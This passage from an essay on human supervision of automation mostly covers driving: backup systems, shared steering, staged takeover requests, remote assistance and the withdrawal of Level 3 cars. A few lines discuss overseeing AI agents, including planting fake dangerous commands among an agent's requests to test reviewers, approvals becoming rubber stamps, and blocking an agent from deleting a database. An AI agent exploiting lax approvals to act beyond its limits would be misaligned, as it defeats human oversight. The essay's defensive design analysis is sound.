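Drivers with the backup hit obstacles 45 times, while people driving by hand with the same laptop task and no help hit none. This weakens the strong support these results otherwise seem to give role reversal. Cabrall and colleagues attribute 18 of the collisions to faults in the way the backup switched on and off. In another 19, the driver tried to avoid the obstacle but couldn't get control back from the automation.

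Those 19 collisions matter because role reversal is supposed to make takeovers unnecessary. A software error meant drivers had to look at the road for four seconds instead of two before the monitor counted them as attentive, and they had less than four seconds for the motorcycle. A better backup would yield control as soon as the driver steered or braked. The 31% comes from records of steering and braking, while the 3% comes from an experimenter's notes on whether people seemed to be trying.

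The researchers preferred a version of the backup that stepped in only if the driver was distracted and the car was also about to leave the road or hit something. It controlled the car for 17% of the drive, compared with 56% for the version that reacted only to where the driver was looking, and people liked it more when the dashboard showed which mode was on. The researchers conclude that it was just as safe, based on how much time the cars spent off the road. But cars using it hit the motorcycle in 33 of 50 encounters, compared with 12 of 52 for the other version, which suggests it was less safe. That difference is hard to interpret, because the other version slowed the car whenever the driver looked away, so some of its drivers may never have reached the motorcycle.

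Half the drivers with a backup saw no sign of it, a design choice meant to keep them from relying on it. Hiding the backup made no clear difference over three minutes, and the car's owner would probably discover it within weeks.

I think the principle is sound, although this particular backup was not. Its main drawback is that the driver can't rest as Google's commuters did.

### Sharing the steering

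In haptic shared control, the driver and the machine both apply force to the steering wheel at the same time, so the driver can feel what the automation is doing and push against it. In traded control, only one of them steers at any moment.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared the two with 24 people in a virtual-reality simulator. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h on a two-way road and overtook slower vehicles. On every automated drive it steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect him. In the traded version, the automation stopped steering when the driver turned the wheel firmly, and gradually resumed once the driver had stopped steering for more than a second.

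Drivers reacted sooner with shared control, by about 1.3 standard deviations, and used less force. They also stayed further from a collision, measured by the shortest time in which the car would have hit the motorcyclist, but by only 0.35 standard deviations. The smoothness of the drive did not differ, and neither did the amount of conflict between the driver's steering and the automation's.

The difference in reaction time may be partly an artefact of how it was measured. With shared control, the researchers counted a reaction when the driver's force opposed the automation's. Someone already gripping the wheel may resist as soon as it moves, before noticing the motorcyclist. The distance from a collision is better evidence because it depends on where the car went. The participants had also heard that the system might cause collisions, and it failed on every drive of less than two minutes,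 so they were ready for it. George and colleagues call their results preliminary and both steering systems simple.

A machine that shares the steering also resists the driver's corrections when it is wrong. Participants complained about this and about the automation conflicting with their intentions. The driver of our van would need to brake, but participants in this experiment had no control over the pedals. She would also have to steer for the whole journey, though with less effort than in an ordinary car.

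Touching the wheel is a weaker form of involvement, and the evidence that it helps is mixed. In the Delft study, supervisors who had to keep a hand on the wheel failed to respond to 4 of 26 obstacles, compared with 12 of 26 for those with their hands off. On Volvo's track, the same rule made no difference. The Delft participants spent most of the drive looking at a laptop, while Volvo's drivers were already watching the road and waiting for the car to act. Keeping a hand on the wheel may therefore help distracted drivers respond without changing a driver's expectation that the car will brake.

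### Asking in stages

If the car has early enough warning of a problem, it can prepare the driver in steps. It might prompt her to pause her film, then to look ahead, then to take over. This suits a motorway exit or roadworks already on the map.

In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) considers an AI system that manages the handover by talking with the driver. A car approaches unfamiliar roadworks and asks its driver to look up. She glances at the road and says she is ready. She may have understood the scene, or she may just be complying. The car could find out by asking her which lane is open, but answering takes time and attention that she needs for the manoeuvre. Feng argues that a question is worthwhile only if the answer improves the driving decision enough to outweigh the delay and distraction. The paper reviews other researchers' findings and doesn't test such a system.

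The last of three prompts five seconds apart would begin ten seconds after the first, by which time our driver would have travelled 300 metres. People may wait for the last prompt, as many drivers did in Schwarz and colleagues' study. The last prompt must therefore leave enough time for a slow user who has done nothing until then. If a design counts the time since the earlier prompts as part of her response time, she will have too little time to take over.

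### Practising manual control and practising failure

Designers could apply Bainbridge's advice about regular manual work by having the car hand back the driving for ten minutes in every hour. This would renew the driver's awareness of the traffic, but she would lose a sixth of her relief from driving. Ten minutes of ordinary driving also wouldn't teach her that the automated system doesn't respond to stopped vehicles.

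Experiencing a failure might make supervisors more likely to respond to the next one. In the Delft study, 10 of the 13 people who supervised with their hands off did not respond to the fallen tree. A minute later, only 2 of the 13 failed to respond to the motorcycle, although they had less time. The researchers attributed this to learning but doubt that it would carry over to real roads, where the next hazard may be years away. Classroom instruction seems even less effective, since many of Volvo's drivers still waited for the car to brake after receiving it.

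Airlines can afford to repeat the lesson regularly in simulators. A car dealer could offer one session on a test track, but somebody would have to pay for it, and it wouldn't reach people who rent or borrow the car. Drivers may also learn to expect the failure they practised and still miss a different one.

Practice at catching failures is much easier to arrange in clinics and software companies. A hospital can add old scans with known answers to a radiologist's queue, and a company can insert a harmless imitation of a dangerous command among an agent's requests. Nobody gets hurt if the supervisor misses one, and the hospital or company learns how many errors she catches. But she has to spend time on the test cases, and she may resent being tested.

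### Help from a distance

Driverless taxi services can use remote assistance, in which a person in an operations centre looks through the car's cameras and advises it, for example by confirming that it may cross a solid line to pass a parked lorry. Sometimes a remote operator steers the car directly, which is harder because pictures and commands take time to travel over the network.

Remote assistance fails the time test in emergencies. The remote assistant has to receive the request and then understand a street she had not been watching, so she starts with less knowledge than someone in the driver's seat. Remote assistance can therefore be used only after a minimal-risk manoeuvre, or in place of one when the car is already moving slowly. Within those limits it is attractive, because a car that has stopped safely can wait for an answer.

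A car that asks for help can't wait indefinitely, and how long it waits depends on how many cars share an assistant. Suppose one person looks after 40 cars, each car asks for help once every ten hours, and each request takes two minutes. The assistant is busy for eight minutes an hour, and most cars get an answer at once. If a power cut then disables the traffic lights and all 40 cars ask together, the last one waits for well over an hour, perhaps in the middle of a junction. The service therefore needs enough people for days like this, which costs more than staffing for an average day.

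The assistant a car calls for help is also a supervisor. If the car proposes an answer and she nearly always agrees, she may come to approve its proposals with little scrutiny, much as coders approve permission prompts. The car also will not call her about something it has failed to detect.

### What happened to Level 3 cars

Level 3 systems brought the takeover request to market, but by late 2026 the European carmakers that had pioneered them had largely withdrawn. United Nations Regulation No. 157 entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection. But countries must also write it into national law, and S&P Global reported in April 2026 that only a few had done so, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic.

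Mercedes-Benz offered its Drive Pilot system in Germany from May 2022 for dense traffic at up to 60 km/h, and later raised the limit to 95 km/h, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* ("Drive Pilot was ahead of its time, Mercedes-Benz admits"). The system was more restricted in the United States. Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, reports that it worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph, and cost $2,500 a year on top of the hardware.

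In 2026 Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class and EQS, citing weak demand and high production costs. *Keine Level-3-Autonomie mehr* ("No more Level 3 autonomy"), in auto motor und sport, adds that the old computer could not handle speeds above 95 km/h. In Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*, the company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, says that a firm that is "too early" has to work out what customers really want. Auto.cz reports that Mercedes is still working on a Level 3 version for speeds up to 130 km/h, with no release date, so Motor1's description of a plan to skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4 sometime after 2030 seems too strong.

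BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the updated 7 Series. Its head of development said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make the technology profitable. Stellantis shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025.

Mercedes is replacing Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, with a more capable Level 2 system that can handle city streets and junctions. CNA's *Mercedes gets German approval for assisted point-to-point driving* reports that German regulators approved the new system in November 2026, with a wider release planned for the first half of 2027. According to S&P Global, the main legal difference between the two levels is that the manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system drives.

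China is cautiously moving the other way. In December 2025 it approved its first two Level 3 models for public roads, both on designated routes. Changan's is limited to 50 km/h in Chongqing and BAIC's to 80 km/h in Beijing. People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving* says drivers may look away briefly but may not close their eyes for long, leave the seat or unfasten the seat belt. If they do, the car prompts them to take over. An official quoted in China Daily's *L3 autonomous driving takes to city streets* (2026) said responsibility could now fall on the driver, the carmaker or the supplier. Volkswagen has a permit to test a Level 3 system in Hefei and aims to deliver cars from the second half of 2027, according to UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system*.

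The carmakers attributed their retreat to cost, demand and hardware, and none said that drivers were too slow to take over. The retreat is therefore little evidence about whether takeover requests are safe, but it shows that a system is hard to sell when its limits keep it out of most traffic. It also makes the driver's job worse. A Drive Pilot owner could read until the car issued a takeover request, while the owner of its replacement has to catch failures that the car may not signal, and on more complicated roads.

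Regulators are preparing for cars with no human ready to take over. A United Nations forum adopted rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers will have to make a documented case that their system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also submit their safety management to audits and monitor how their cars perform after sale, according to UN News (2026). In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation (FIA) welcomed clear rules but warned that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving, and that regulators should not underestimate what they ask of human supervisors.

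### Matching the design to the job

The right design depends on how long the supervisor has to act, whether the machine signals its failures, and whether she has trained for them.

| Time to act | Failure | Untrained supervisor | Trained supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Announced | The machine handles the immediate danger and stops safely if nobody responds | A distinct alarm for a response she has rehearsed, with a safe stop behind it |
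| Seconds | Silent | The person does the task and the machine backs her up | Shared control, short shifts and regular practice with failures |
| Minutes or longer | Announced | Staged requests, or a safe stop followed by remote help | Staged requests that show what the machine has been compensating for |
| Minutes or longer | Silent | An independent check, and a block on actions that nobody can undo | Planted errors, regular manual work and enough reviewers |

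The entries for silent failures are the least certain. The evidence for shared control comes from one small study in which every drive contained a failure, and nobody has shown that planted errors keep a reviewer alert for years. The entry for a driver who is alerted and has seconds to take over is more certain, because a car that can stop by itself passes the time test however slowly she responds.

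Several of these designs work well together. A Level 3 car needs a speed limit as well as a safe stop, and a coding agent can ask for approval of its plan while software blocks it from deleting a database.

Our driver has only seconds to take over, gets no warning and has had no training. Limiting her car to 69 km/h wouldn't help, because that limit applies only if the car detects the van. She needs either a car that stops for the van by itself, or one that leaves the driving to her and has an independent emergency brake that can detect a stopped vehicle at motorway speed.
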